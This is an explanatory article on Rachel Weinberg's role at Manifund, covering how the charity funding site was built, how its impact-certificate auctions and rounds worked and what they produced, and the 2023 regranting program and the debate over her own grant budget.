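# Rachel Weinberg's work on Manifund: the platform, impact certificates and regranting

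## How Manifund began and what Weinberg built

Rachel Weinberg is a programmer and program manager who co-founded Manifund, a US charity that runs a public website for funding charitable projects. Many of those projects are in AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Weinberg studied mathematics at Tufts University and ran the campus group for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. She described her job on Manifund's people page as "Building this site!", and Manifund calls her its founding engineer in *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a 2026 list of people it hoped would make grants. By 2026 she had become a senior program manager at Constellation, an AI safety research center, and had founded The Curve, an AI conference.

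Manifund's early team was very small. In 2023, Weinberg worked full-time and her co-founder, Austin Chen, about half-time, and Manifund sent $2.06 million to 88 projects, according to its review of the year. Technical AI safety received $1.57 million, roughly three-quarters of the total. One anonymous donor had offered $1.5 million for the year's grants, so the total reflects that donor's trust at least as much as the website's reach. Manifund's home page now lists a running total of 520 projects and $18 million.

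Chen and Weinberg wrote the 2023 review together, and most of the other documents from this period come from one or both of them.

### Manifold and its charity

Manifund grew out of Manifold, a prediction-market company that Chen co-founded. On a prediction market, people trade shares in the possible answers to a question about the future, and the price of each answer estimates its probability. Manifold's traders use a play currency called mana.

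In 2022 the company set up a nonprofit, Manifold for Charity, so that traders could donate their winnings to charities they chose. A $500,000 grant from the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded the donations. As Manifund later explained, the company wanted to give mana, its currency, some real value and to let its best traders decide where donations went. The program also had a public-relations benefit, since "gambling for charity" is easier to defend than gambling for fake money. The company itself remained for-profit, and it warned users that money they put into mana would not be tax-deductible. In the same announcement, it made its entire codebase public, a practice Manifund later adopted.

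After FTX collapsed in November 2022, it was unclear what should happen to the unspent part of the grant. A few months later, Manifold had spent some of the grant on the charity program and on developing its platform, and was holding the rest in an account until the question was settled.

The donation program never became central to Manifund. By the end of 2023 the team was only maintaining it, with a cap of $10,000 a month, and rated it four out of ten. Its lasting contribution was the legal entity, a charity that could already receive and pay out donations, which was most of what a new funding program needed legally. Manifund still operates under the registered name Manifold for Charity.

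### Scott Alexander's request

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) and runs its grant program, ACX Grants, pushed for a new website. He wanted to run a future round of the grants on impact certificates, which are tradable shares in charitable projects. Investors fund a project at the start by buying its certificates. If a retroactive funder (a donor who pays for work already done) later rewards the results, the payment goes to whoever holds the certificates. In ACX's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Update*, Alexander wrote that the main attraction is that investors, rather than foundations, predict which projects will succeed and bear the losses when they fail.

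Economists and bloggers had discussed the idea for years, but nobody had run a notable marketplace for it. Alexander therefore asked for a small trial. Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* offered $20,000 for forecasting projects and described the round as a "lower-stakes test of the technology". Manifold's team would handle the software. Manifund recalled that Chen and Alexander chose forecasting because Alexander felt qualified to judge it.

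Alexander's instructions to readers show roughly what the site had to do. A project's creator needed a page on which to describe the work and ask for between $250 and $20,000. The default setting was for creators who only wanted funding and had no interest in certificates, but an advanced setting let them sell some of their shares and keep the rest. Investors needed a way to register and, if asked, to prove that they met the US legal test for an "accredited investor", which is based on wealth or income. The site also had to auction the shares, with the auctions closing on March 8, and let holders trade them afterwards. A checkbox marked projects that were outside Alexander's contest and so had no promise of a payout.

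That was a fair amount to build for a $20,000 round. Judging would not start until September 1, though, so the team had about six months before it needed to pay any retroactive prizes.

### How Weinberg came to the project

Weinberg had already built one website about charitable funding. In late January 2023, *OpenBook* (Weinberg and Chen, 2023) introduced openbook.fyi, a searchable collection of about 4,000 EA grants. Visitors could look up grants by donor, recipient or cause, and open an organization's page to see everything it had given and received. Donors could check how much money a group already had, and applicants could see what a funder had supported before.

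Weinberg credited others with much of the work. Vipul Naik and Issa Rice had compiled most of the data for their own donations website and released it openly, so Weinberg wrote that "I mostly just had to build the UI" (user interface). Chen had supplied the idea, some of the code and many hours of debugging. Weinberg added recent grants from several large funders and removed some donations from the Gates Foundation and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin that were far larger than the rest.

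In comments under the announcement, readers reported wrong cause labels, duplicate entries for the same charity and a back button that wiped out their search. Weinberg answered most of them within a day or two and fixed several of the faults, but admitted that the back button was harder to fix. Keeping the data current was the weak point. Some funders published spreadsheets that a script could read, but data from others had to be copied by hand, and Weinberg did not want to spend more than about three hours a month on updates.

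In July 2023, Chen gave the fullest account of the hiring in the comments on Manifund's post announcing its regranting program. Chen was replying to a reader who saw a conflict of interest in Weinberg's role. Alexander had asked Manifold for an impact market "around February", but its existing staff were busy. Chen knew Weinberg's programming from projects such as OpenBook and, after checking with Alexander and the charity's board of advisors, offered Weinberg a six-week consulting engagement. Chen then renewed it and turned it into a full-time job. The 2023 review describes Weinberg as joining full-time from the start, but Chen's account is earlier and more detailed, so it is probably more reliable.

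Chen, who hired Weinberg, also gave her work measured praise, saying it was comparable to what one would expect of a new graduate at Google.

### The first version and its date

Chen and Weinberg built the first version of the site together in about two weeks. The primary documents all date it to early 2023, though they differ slightly on the month. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application*, a 2023 request to the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, says that Manifund "started in Jan 2023" by building the certificate site. Manifund's application to the startup program Y Combinator later that year says that the two founders "shipped the MVP together in Feb", meaning the simplest version of the product that people could use. Some secondary pages date Manifund to 2022, which is when the charity began, not the website.

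February is the better date for the launch because Alexander's announcement that month sent readers to a working site. It appeared on February 24, 2023, the date Scene Wiki's *Manifund* gives for the first mention of Manifund in the blog's archive. OpenBook had gone public four weeks earlier. Planning may well have begun in January, since Chen had helped with OpenBook and could have judged Weinberg's work before its release.

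The launch went smoothly enough for the round to go ahead. Sixteen people had submitted projects by the last day for entries, and investors funded 18 projects, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*.

### Who did what in 2023

After the launch, the two founders took on different jobs. Weinberg wrote in July 2023 that she was "basically the sole person pushing code". The Y Combinator application from that autumn describes both founders as technical, but says Weinberg coded more while Chen handled marketing, fundraising and communications. Sources differ on Chen's hours. The Open Philanthropy application has him spending about 30% of his time on Manifold, which would leave more than half for Manifund, while the year-end review says "about halftime". In both accounts, Weinberg was the only full-time person.

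In a July 2023 newsletter, Manifund credited Weinberg with two improvements made in the week after the regranting launch. One let users vote grant proposals up or down, which helped the team and its grantmakers decide which applications to look at first. The other redesigned the proposal summary cards to emphasize how much more money each project could use.

Outsiders can check the claim about authorship because Manifund's code is open source, in a repository under Manifold's name. Chen invited technically minded critics to read Weinberg's commits, the dated records of her changes to the code. The developer guide describes a web application with its own database, optional Google sign-in, and a connection to the payments company Stripe.

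Manifund reused its code when it began a second line of work, regranting, in the middle of 2023. In regranting, a donor gives grant budgets to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who each decide where the money goes. The Future Fund had run a large program of this kind in 2022. Manifund started its own during the long wait for the first certificate projects to finish, and it already had most of what it needed: a site with public project pages, a registered charity and a process for paying people. It also began an open call, a standing invitation to post a public funding proposal that anyone could support. The open call drew 150 proposals in 2023.

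By the end of the year, Manifund handled certificates, regranting and small public donations on one website. The team described it as the first site to support trading in impact certificates, and believed it held the largest public database of EA grant applications. Weinberg's earlier project had made it easier to see which grants funders had made, and Manifund also let readers see the applications and the discussion before a decision.

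### Software for other funders

In 2023, Weinberg built another site, leaf-board.org, without Chen. EA Funds, a group of funds that makes grants in several cause areas, received many applications, and applicants had trouble finding out where they stood. The site was a dashboard that read from EA Funds' own system and showed each applicant how far their application had progressed. Manifund reported that Weinberg "shipped the entire site from scratch" in under two weeks.

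Chen and Weinberg also used the dashboard project to test whether Manifund could act as a software consultancy, raising the general quality of software in EA by building tools for other organizations. They rated the project seven out of ten and took it as proof that they could deliver good websites quickly. It does support the claim about speed, but it doesn't show whether there was steady demand for such work. Manifund published no figures on how many applicants used the dashboard.

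The two organizations discussed going further, with a common application form, shared notes on grantees or merged financial operations. Manifund put online undated notes of a conversation between Chen and a counterpart at EA Funds. The two thought that connecting EA Funds' grants to Manifund would probably take fewer than five days of programming. Privacy was the bigger obstacle, because Manifund published everything, whereas 32 of about 300 recent EA Funds grants had been private. Chen suggested a fee of 5% on public grants and perhaps 30% on private ones, because private grants required more administration. The counterpart found 30% very high, and Chen conceded that it might be. They sketched a trial with one or two public grants of about $30,000.

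If those notes are representative, handling payments, legal checks and confidentiality for other funders was harder than programming well for them. A team of two had little time for this operational work.

### What the team lacked at the end of 2023

Chen and Weinberg were fairly blunt about Manifund's gaps, and the main practical one was staffing. They counted 1.5 full-time positions and thought the output per person was "pretty impressive", but the team was too small for everything they wanted to do. In the Open Philanthropy application, they wanted a full-time grantmaker who could take on a role like a co-founder's. In the review a few months later, they instead listed an engineer to share Weinberg's work and someone to lead a program and raise money for it. Both founders were also wary of hiring too many people before they knew which program worked best. The board needed attention too,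 since two of its three members had joined when the organization only passed on traders' donations.

Money for running the organization was scarce. By around September 2023, according to the longer text of Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application*, the charity had raised about $2.4 million since it began: $1.5 million from the anonymous donor, $0.5 million from the Future Fund and $0.4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker. Much of this was meant to be given away. The team asked Open Philanthropy for $5 million and did not get it, and pitches to Y Combinator and the grant program Lightspeed also failed. Chen and Weinberg had meant to look for donors outside EA, among technology founders and financial traders, but admitted they had never seriously tried.

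Manifund's lack of a community seems to have bothered Chen most, because Manifold had one. Manifold's traders wrote their own questions and shared them elsewhere, which brought in new users. Nobody spent free time on Manifund. The closest thing it had to a lively group was the regrantors' chat channel, which went quiet after a couple of months. Chen wondered whether real money made people more businesslike. A related weakness was the team's treatment of grantees, who got their money faster than they would elsewhere but got only slightly better feedback and had little contact with the team after the grant was made.

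Chen and Weinberg were least sure about the criticism that Manifund lacked focus. They suspected that they were running too many programs for an organization of their size, since each took a lot of time to organize and fund. But they also believed that their advantage over other funders was trying odd ideas quickly. The plans at the end of the review mostly favor odd ideas: much larger certificate prizes, a service for hosting other people's contests, accounts for wealthy donors to hold their charitable money, and a possible merger with OpenBook, the grants database that had helped Weinberg get the job.

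## Impact certificates: how the market worked and what it produced

Charitable projects on Manifund raised money much as startups do. A founder posted a proposal with a minimum funding goal, and investors bid for shares in an auction that usually closed a week or two later. If the bids met the goal, the founder got the money and the winning bidders got shares. If the bids fell short, nobody paid and the project did not go ahead. Investors could then trade their shares in funded projects until a retroactive funder offered to buy them.

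### The auction and the buyout

In each bid, an investor offered an amount of money and gave the highest valuation of the whole project that they would accept. Manifund's user guide, *Impact certificates*, gives the example of a pandemic-forecasting project that needs at least $5,000 and attracts four bids.

| Bid | Highest valuation the bidder accepts | Total bid at this valuation or above | Share of the project that total would buy |
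|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | 10% |
| $3,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | 50% |
| $2,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | 100% |
| $3,000 | $5,000 | $9,000 | more than 100% |

The site works down the list from the highest valuation until the bids are enough to buy the whole project. They fall short at $10,000 and $8,000, but at $6,000 the first three bids total exactly $6,000, so they take all the shares and the fourth bidder gets none. All three investors buy at the $6,000 valuation, including the one who would have accepted $10,000, whose $1,000 buys a sixth of the project instead of a tenth. The $3,000 bid buys half and the $2,000 bid a third. The founder receives $6,000, which is $1,000 more than the minimum.

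With fewer bidders, a project may sell only some of its shares or fail to get funded. Bids of $2,000 and $3,000, both at a $10,000 valuation, would meet the funding goal but buy only half the shares, and the rest would stay on sale at the same valuation. Two bids of $2,000 each at a $5,000 valuation would leave the project $1,000 short, and it would get nothing.

Suppose the forecasting model works, and a foundation decides the project did $18,000 worth of good. It offers to buy every share at that valuation. The investor who paid $3,000 for half the project receives $9,000, a profit of $6,000. If no funder had wanted the certificates, the investor would have lost the $3,000.

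The foundation's benefit is less obvious, since the work is already finished. In a 2023 call for grant applications, which Scene Wiki reproduces, Alexander wrote that the buyer becomes the project's "spiritual owner" and gets some social credit for funding it. The purchase also gives investors a reason to back the next project of the same kind.

### Who could invest

US securities law limited who could take part. In Astral Codex Ten's announcement of the 2023 round, Alexander wrote that supporters of impact markets had sought legal guidance for years without getting a clear answer. The Future Fund had then obtained a legal opinion that the markets were legal if only accredited investors took part. Alexander believed the lawyers worked for FTX, so he did not entirely trust the opinion. He planned to comply as well as he could and, if the government objected, to stop and refund up to $20,000.

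Investors therefore needed a net worth above $1 million, or an income of at least $200,000 in each of the previous two years ($300,000 for a married couple), which ruled out most people. A reader raised this problem in the comments on Chen and Weinberg's *Manifund x AI Worldviews* (2023), which announced a later round. Weinberg eventually replied that the team had built a way for everyone to join. Anyone could now add money to a Manifund account as a tax-deductible donation and invest it in certificates. They could give any profits to charity but could never withdraw them.

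This solved the access problem by changing investors' reward. Successful investors in the later rounds could direct more money to charity, a much weaker incentive than cash.

### The 2023 forecasting round

Alexander had warned that investors would lose money on average if they put in more than the $20,000 he was offering. They put in $33,220 across the 18 projects anyway.

Five judges, including Alexander and Chen, then valued each project, and the median of their valuations became the offer. The medians totaled $21,125, and at those prices only one project would have made a profit for its investors. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two others they especially liked, which brought the payout to about $31,000 and the number of profitable projects to three. Founders received part of that money for the shares they had kept, so investors received less than the full payout.

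The most successful investment was in a series of workshops on rationality and EA at the University of Maryland. Max Morawski, who taught there, expected about 10 students and got 60. The judges valued the project at $7,500. The investor Benjamin Cosman had bought all the shares for $300, so Cosman received 25 times the original stake and Morawski got none of the gain, though Alexander offered to cover some of Morawski's other expenses.

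The other two were OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for college students, and Manifolio, a tool that calculates how much to bet on Manifold. OPTIC's largest investor turned $3,306 into $6,072, and Manifolio's six investors turned $4,000 into $6,900. These investors profited because the offers were raised. Chen, a judge and a funder of the prizes, was also one of Manifolio's investors, and the tool was useful to Chen's own company. Alexander acknowledged the overlap but allowed it, partly because this was a trial and partly because Chen was still giving money away overall.

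Some of Manifund's figures differ slightly from Alexander's. Its review of 2023 has a $30,000 prize pool shared among 20 projects, while its *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* has $31,000 and 18 projects, which matches his. Its *Prize rounds* lists 29 projects, presumably because it includes proposals that never found investors.

### Four out of ten, or seven

Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. He was pleased that it had worked at all. Projects got funding, nobody found a loophole that cost him unlimited money, and nobody had complained of being cheated. He was mainly disappointed by the investors' choices. The best-funded project, at $8,000, subsidized markets on the prediction site Polymarket, and the judges couldn't see what it added to the many real-money markets already there.

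Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a site that presents prediction-market forecasts in the style of a newspaper. Its creator had valued it at $20,000, more than any investor would pay, and built it with his own money. The judges later valued it at $6,000, which would have made it the second most successful project in the round. Alexander pointed out that an ordinary grant program would have handled this easily by paying the creator what the site cost to build.

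He also thought the market was artificial. It had one buyer with a fixed budget, and everyone had to sell after six months. Some projects weren't finished by then, so the judges had to guess how they would turn out, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. The hardest case was Devansh Mehta's attempt to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander let Mehta and the main investor choose between taking the $1,000 and waiting until the project was finished, when he would pay between $0 and $10,000.

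Commenting on Alexander's results, Chen said he would have scored the round at about 6. He argued that the Polymarket project distorted the figures, because a relative of its founder had supplied $7,400 of the $8,000. Excluding that project, investors had spent about $26,000 on work that the judges and sponsors valued at between $21,000 and $31,000, which seemed reasonable to him. Even so, the results made him think that early-stage projects might do better with one organization choosing them carefully than with a competitive market.

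By the end of the year, Manifund had settled on a score of 7 out of 10, both for this round and for certificates generally. The team was mainly judging whether the site could take a project from proposal to payout, which it could. But the team also conceded in its review that the projects were probably weaker than those in the original ACX Grants. Alexander's lower score seems the better guide to whether investors made good funding decisions, which was the reason for having a market.

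One reader suggested that the funders could have prevented the Polymarket mistake by publishing a short first impression of every proposal. Alexander replied that this would defeat the purpose, because ACX Grants had received about 500 applications in its previous round and writing about each would take longer than judging them in the usual way. He preferred to recruit more buyers, so that investors would not have to predict one small group's taste.

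### Essays and monthly prizes

The second round began within weeks of the first. Open Philanthropy was holding an essay contest on AI with $225,000 in prizes, and Chen and Weinberg invited entrants to sell a share of any winnings. For authors, this was mostly insurance. Someone who sold 20% of an essay at a $5,000 valuation would get $1,000 whatever the judges decided and keep 80% of any prize. Manifund offered $50 for 5% of every good-faith entry.

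Open Philanthropy allowed the sales but was not a partner, because Manifund asked too late to arrange a partnership. The team had to approach the essayists one by one, and most said no. Five agreed, none of them winners, and the team rated the round 2 out of 10. The round cost little to run because the software already existed. The team also doubted that certificates suited essays, because the investment usually arrived after the author had done the work.

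A second attempt at essays, with official backing, did not go much better. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, ran a contest that closed in early 2024 and offered $6,000 in prizes. Manifund had hoped for 50 to 100 entries, but its page for the round lists nine. Contestants found the certificates confusing, and no investors were interested.

Manifund's Manifold Community Fund ran from November 2023 to February 2024 and offered up to $30,000 for projects that helped Manifold. It gave rough guidance on prices, such as $2 for each new user or $300 for a good blog post, and paid $16,000 to 12 projects. The fund experimented with the rules more deliberately, changing three parts of the earlier design.

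Manifold's team evaluated the projects every month instead of once at the end, and offered to buy certificates each time. Holders could sell or wait for a better offer. The written comments were useful to founders, but nobody accepted an offer before the final round. Each offer covered only the work done so far, so it was always worth keeping certificates for a project with more work to come. The judges also tired of the job. Fewer took part each month, and the last evaluation was a month late.

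The site also added an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to buy or sell shares at a price set by a formula. Earlier certificates had hardly traded, because a seller had to find a buyer. Trading increased, but prices were too high. Traders could not short a project, or bet that its price would fall, so skeptics who owned no shares could not push the price down. The program also needed some cash and shares to start with, which pushed up the opening valuations.

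Finally, Manifund dropped the auction, and founders named an amount and a valuation. This was easier to explain but harder to use well. In an auction, a founder could set a low minimum and let investors offer more. Under the new system, the minimum and the target were the same number, so a founder who asked for too much might get nothing.

Most of these changes did not last. The best projects in the fund got no money from investors at the start, which is the strongest evidence against the market. Their founders did the work anyway and could still win prizes, so Manifund concluded in a May 2024 update that a simple prize would have worked just as well. Chen wrote the update and mostly used "we", which makes it hard to tell which design decisions were Weinberg's.

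### ACX Grants 2024 and the $500 budgets

The largest round combined certificates with ordinary grants. In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, Alexander said he would fund his favorites directly and the other applicants could try the impact market. He and his advisers gave $1.35 million to 33 projects, by Manifund's count. About 140 of the other applicants qualified for the market and expressed interest, but only 44 had completed the paperwork when the market opened in March 2024. Alexander asked anyone who had not heard from Manifund to email Weinberg.

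This time there were five retroactive funders. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* lists four: the following year's ACX Grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. The Animal Welfare Fund joined later. Manifund had hoped to attract donors from outside EA's usual areas, such as biology research, but nearly all the money came from funders in or close to the movement.

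Alexander and Manifund also screened out projects that might do serious harm. An investor in a dangerous project can profit if it goes well but loses only their investment if it goes badly, so a market could encourage reckless bets. Alexander thought this risk was especially high in AI safety and EA community-building. These were also the areas he was most reluctant to judge himself, so applications in them were more likely than others to end up on the market.

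Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects, less than 4% of what Alexander gave out directly. Manifund said investment was low because Alexander had already funded the obviously good projects, the remaining ones were so varied that investors struggled to compare them, and both founders and investors found the auction confusing.

A reader of Manifund's 2024 invitation to investors raised a more basic problem. Many of the projects would take years to show results, so after 12 months the funders would know little more than at the start. Investors would then be predicting the funders' opinions more than the projects' impact. Manifund conceded that the round would provide little value in that case, but expected enough new information to appear within the year.

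When interest proved low, Manifund gave each participant $500 of charitable money to invest in certificates, in a program it called micro-regranting. Anton Makiievskyi, a donor, provided all the money. Lily Jordan, a consultant to Manifund, got the program started, and within about a week the team had approved 24 of 26 applicants. The participants allocated about $17,000 in total, including an extra $5,000 that Makiievskyi gave to one participant whose comments had impressed him.

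Manifund called the program a huge success, and the 17 participants who answered its survey rated the experience 3.8 out of 5 on average. Participants left detailed comments, which founders seemed to enjoy. But each participant's $500 was too little to fund most projects, so they had to coordinate, and few did. One micro-regrantor divided the budget into five parts of $100, accidentally gave the first as an ordinary donation, and bid the others on four projects. A week before the auction closed, two of the four were still more than $7,000 short. Other participants disliked being asked to think about profit at all. The program produced more discussion than the market had on its own, though mostly because it gave people someone else's money to invest.

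### What to pay for a long shot

Weinberg's clearest public argument about certificates was about the prices in this round. The funders had agreed to judge finished projects as if they were new applications that were certain to succeed. Alexander gave the example of an AI safety conference that would merit a $20,000 grant and had a 50% chance of going well. If it went well, the funder would pay $40,000 for the certificates. Half of such conferences would fail and earn nothing, so the average cost would still be $20,000.

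A reader on the EA Forum objected that funders would lose out. Suppose a project costs $1 and produces results that a funder values at $10. With an ordinary grant, the funder spends $1 and is $9 better off. If the funder instead waits and pays full value for the results, it spends $10, and the whole gain goes to the investors or the founder. The founder could scare investors away, pay the $1 personally and collect $10 later.

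Weinberg answered that the funders had not agreed to pay full value in that sense. They would start from the grant they would have made and adjust it for the risk that had since disappeared. This would give them the same surplus as usual, and they would know more when deciding how much to pay.

The reader then asked a harder question, about how much a funder should pay for a project that succeeds after the funder has turned it down. In the example, a project costs $10, and the funder gives it a 1% chance of producing $100 of value and a 99% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is only $1, so the funder turns it down. A more optimistic investor pays for it, and it succeeds.

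Weinberg said the funder should "just pay $100", while noting that each funder might handle such cases differently. If the funder's odds were right, 99 out of 100 projects like this would fail and cost it nothing, so it would pay an average of $1 per project, which is what it thought they were worth. Investors who spent $10 on each would profit only if more than one in ten succeeded. They would have to be much better than the funder at spotting winners, which is what an impact market is meant to reward.

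This deals well with the fear that funders would overpay for luck but only partly answers the original objection. A funder who pays $100 for something worth $100 to it breaks even, whereas a good grant is worth more than it costs. Weinberg's earlier rule avoided that problem by starting from the grant the funder would have made, but in this case there would have been no grant. Weinberg also argued that funders' valuations would not be wildly high, because they already depend on what else the money could buy, which is mostly other people's work at normal wages. Another reader pointed out that Alexander had already taken first pick of the applications, which should have left few obvious bargains for investors.

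Alexander later agreed that the rule was unclear. In *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* (2025), he called the promise to use the same standard "meaningless/underspecified", because the judges would now have a track record to look at. He could ask experts what the results were worth, or trick them into thinking the projects were new, though he had trouble imagining how the trick would work in practice. By then, investors had put their money in more than a year earlier.

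### Manifund's change of view

In its 2023 review, Manifund still called impact certificates its "most exciting project", with the potential to transform charitable funding. By the May 2024 update, after three more rounds, it was "less excited by impact certs than before". Investors were hard to attract, and the team had not found any use where certificates led to better funding decisions. It turned to regranting, prize challenges and a forecasting festival.

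In 2026, after nobody signed up for a conference session he had proposed on the future of impact markets, Chen concluded that the original plan to prove the idea through small trials had failed. He thought the system was too complicated to be worthwhile at a small scale, because people with the skills of a good startup investor are scarce and coordinating them with founders and funders takes a lot of work. He now believed that many charitable founders could get most of the benefits by setting up an ordinary company, under laws people already understand. Small donors could buy shares in the company, and large donors could pay it for good results.

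Chen still considered impact markets the best known way to coordinate large-scale philanthropy, and thought the growing amount of AI money going to charity made this a good time to revisit them. AI might also make it cheaper to value unusual projects. For the time being, he planned only to run demonstrations with fake dollars and publish estimates of impact, to persuade donors that Manifund's valuations were worth trusting.

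## The 2023 regranting program and Weinberg's own grants

Manifund began regranting because a donor wanted it. In May 2023, Chen and Weinberg were introduced to the anonymous donor of the $1.5 million, whom they call "D". D had liked the Future Fund's regranting program and wanted to give the money away the same way. Chen and Weinberg were sympathetic because a Future Fund regrantor had started Manifold's first investment round, and because they had seen how slowly other funders had paid since FTX's collapse. They also hoped to persuade regrantors and grantees to try impact certificates later.

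They announced the program in July with 14 regrantors and roughly $2 million to spend over six months. D nominated the regrantors with the largest budgets, up to $400,000 each. Manifund picked the rest, who had about $50,000 each, and paid for their budgets mostly with a general support grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Chen and Weinberg each took one of these smaller budgets.

### Following one grant

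Weinberg's first grant went to Rachel Freedman, a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. Freedman worked on how AI systems learn goals from rewards and mentored junior researchers. She wanted help with medical and other expenses so that she could spend her time on research instead of taking outside work. Weinberg found her application through the Nonlinear Network, a service that showed funding applications to many donors at once.

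Manifund's *Medical Expenses for CHAI PhD Student*, the public record of the grant, lists Freedman's costs in order of priority so that donors could see what more money would pay for. Weinberg's write-up followed a standard form that covered the case for the grant, any reservations, how she chose the amount and any conflicts of interest. Other regrantors could then comment or contribute. Chen liked the idea but wanted to see Freedman's pay compared with industry salaries. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher with one of the large budgets, later added $10,000.

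Before releasing money, Manifund checked that each grant was legal, legitimate and consistent with its charitable mission. It could veto a grant for any reason but promised to defer strongly to its regrantors. Regrantors could fund their own projects if they accepted closer scrutiny. After approval, the money went into the recipient's account on the site. Manifund's transaction record shows that Freedman withdrew $13,043 and later $10,000, everything she had received. Chen and Weinberg expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation between regrantor and recipient.

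The Future Fund had worked on a very different scale, giving away about $100 million in six months. It had also paid its regrantors, whereas Manifund's were volunteers. In the comments on the announcement, Chen wrote that Manifund had gone back and forth on whether to pay them. He thought paying by the grant, by the hour or by commission all seemed tricky, and he suspected that the Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives.

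Manifund also let anyone add money to a regrantor's budget. Chen and Weinberg thought this would help donors who cared about the long-term future but had no charity evaluator like GiveWell to recommend where to give. Few donors did so, and individuals who gave through the site in 2023 nearly always chose particular projects.

The most contentious difference was that Manifund published every grant, including the names and the regrantor's reasoning. One commenter thought that details like Freedman's expenses should eventually be visible only to donors. Another pointed out that publicity is worse for people with unusual names, because anyone who searches for them will find the page. Chen replied that ideally almost nothing would be private, though he gave a 30% chance that Manifund would change course within a year. Weinberg treated publicity as something the grant should compensate for. She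 first offered Freedman $10,000, and they settled on $13,000 after discussing what it would mean to have her name on the page.

Being a regrantor also changed what Weinberg built. Besides the voting buttons and new summary cards from the first week, she listed changes to the questions in the write-up form, how founders set funding targets, and how the site displayed projects that still needed money. She had also fixed many small things that were ugly, slow or broken.

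### What the regrantors did with the money

Manifund added four regrantors from its applicants after the launch, and a few others withdrew or never became active. By the end of the year it counted 16 regrantors.

| | Large budgets | Small budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 5 | 11 |
| Typical limit | about $400,000 | about $50,000 |
| Total pool | $1.4 million | $400,000 |
| Grants they started | 5 | 11 |
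| Grants they supported | 15 | 41 |
| Manifund's own score | 7 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 |

About $1.9 million of the $2.06 million that Manifund sent to projects in 2023 came from regrantors. The open call's 150 proposals brought in another $95,000 from about 40 individual donors, most of whom the team had not known before. The largest donation was $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent AI safety researcher.

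The open call was meant to find projects for regrantors, and it found some. Chen spent half his budget on projects from the call, including $2,500 for Neuronpedia, which was then a proposal for a game and later became a tool that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to study AI models. But regrantors generally preferred projects they had found themselves, and the team had to screen a steady flow of applications that were often weak or unsuitable. Manifund rated the open call 6 out of 10.

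Manifund committed money slowly at first, with about $70,000 across six grants a week after the launch. Chen guessed that this was because regrantors were busy, write-ups took time and people were playing "funder chicken", each waiting for someone else to pay. He organized an online evening for everyone to work on their write-ups together.

The large regrantors D had chosen had strong credentials and good judgment, but they also had many other demands on their time, and $400,000 was not enough to make them put those aside. Hubinger was the exception; he made nine grants, and Manifund increased his budget. At a review in September, D thought the grants had turned out somewhat better than expected, but much of the large pool was still unspent in December.

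Hubinger and two other large regrantors, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave, then used up their budgets in the last weeks of the year. Manifund had not expected this and could not pay for everything the regrantors recommended. It refused two grants it would normally have approved, and apologized to both applicants for possibly raising false hopes. Chen and Weinberg also doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared in late December. Some of the money could probably have gone to better projects, or to the same projects months earlier. They concluded that a budget with a fixed expiration date had encouraged people to wait.

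The program's main advantage was supposed to be speed, and some grants were made quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another large regrantor, gave $200,000 for computing costs on a group of alignment projects a few days after their mentor, Ethan Perez, told him they were short of money. He gave the same amount again two months later, after seeing some progress.

Large grants by busy regrantors remained a weak point. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, reviewed some of the grants soon after joining Manifund's staff and picked out three that seemed poor uses of the program. Aschenbrenner had given $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, Gleave $100,000 to the policy group SaferAI, and Hendrycks $250,000 to a publication run by his own organization. Chen added that each was a large grant from a single, extremely busy regrantor to an established organization.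 He thought the recipients did good work but could have raised money in other ways. Hendrycks objected that it was too early to judge the publication, which had been out for only a couple of weeks.

### The objection to Weinberg's budget

The sharpest criticism of the July announcement concerned Weinberg. An anonymous commenter objected that she had $50,000 to give away despite little relevant experience, apparently because of her relationship with Chen. The commenter thought they were dating, but Chen said they had married the month before. The commenter had no evidence of bad intent but wondered whether "corrupt" was too strong a word.

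Chen pointed to the consultations he had held before hiring Weinberg. He described consulting about the job, not the grant budget, though at least one reader took him to mean that the board of advisors had approved the whole arrangement. His main defense of the budget was that he and Weinberg needed to use their own product. He invited critics to judge the website, Weinberg's code and her first two grants for themselves, and to apply for a budget if they thought they could do better.

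Weinberg agreed with much of the criticism. She had been uncomfortable with the idea and at first told Chen she didn't want to do it. She wrote that she was "not qualified to be a grant maker", in the sense that nobody else would have hired her as one, and that she did not particularly want the power. But she thought the improvements to the site had made it worthwhile. Another reader was surprised that the two saw themselves as grantmakers. Weinberg answered that she saw herself as someone who built infrastructure, and that making grants helped her do it better.

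Several readers accepted that she needed real money but not that she needed $50,000. One suggested a budget of $10,000, with each grant a fifth of the size. Linch, a commenter who had made grants himself, had some sympathy for a budget of $5,000 or $10,000, but he doubted that pretend money would work, because applicants would know they were doing the tester a favor. Chen thought $10,000 was too small because it would cover only a month or two of someone's salary, which amounted to a single grant.

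The critics had the stronger argument. Weinberg did first offer Freedman $10,000, but Chen's $2,500 grant for Neuronpedia, made the same month, became one of Manifund's favorite examples of a successful grant. Five or six grants of $2,500 would have tested every part of the site.

Weinberg also argued that the money would otherwise have sat in a bank account. That may have been true when the program began, but within a week of the launch Manifund had a waitlist of promising regrantors and no budgets to give them.

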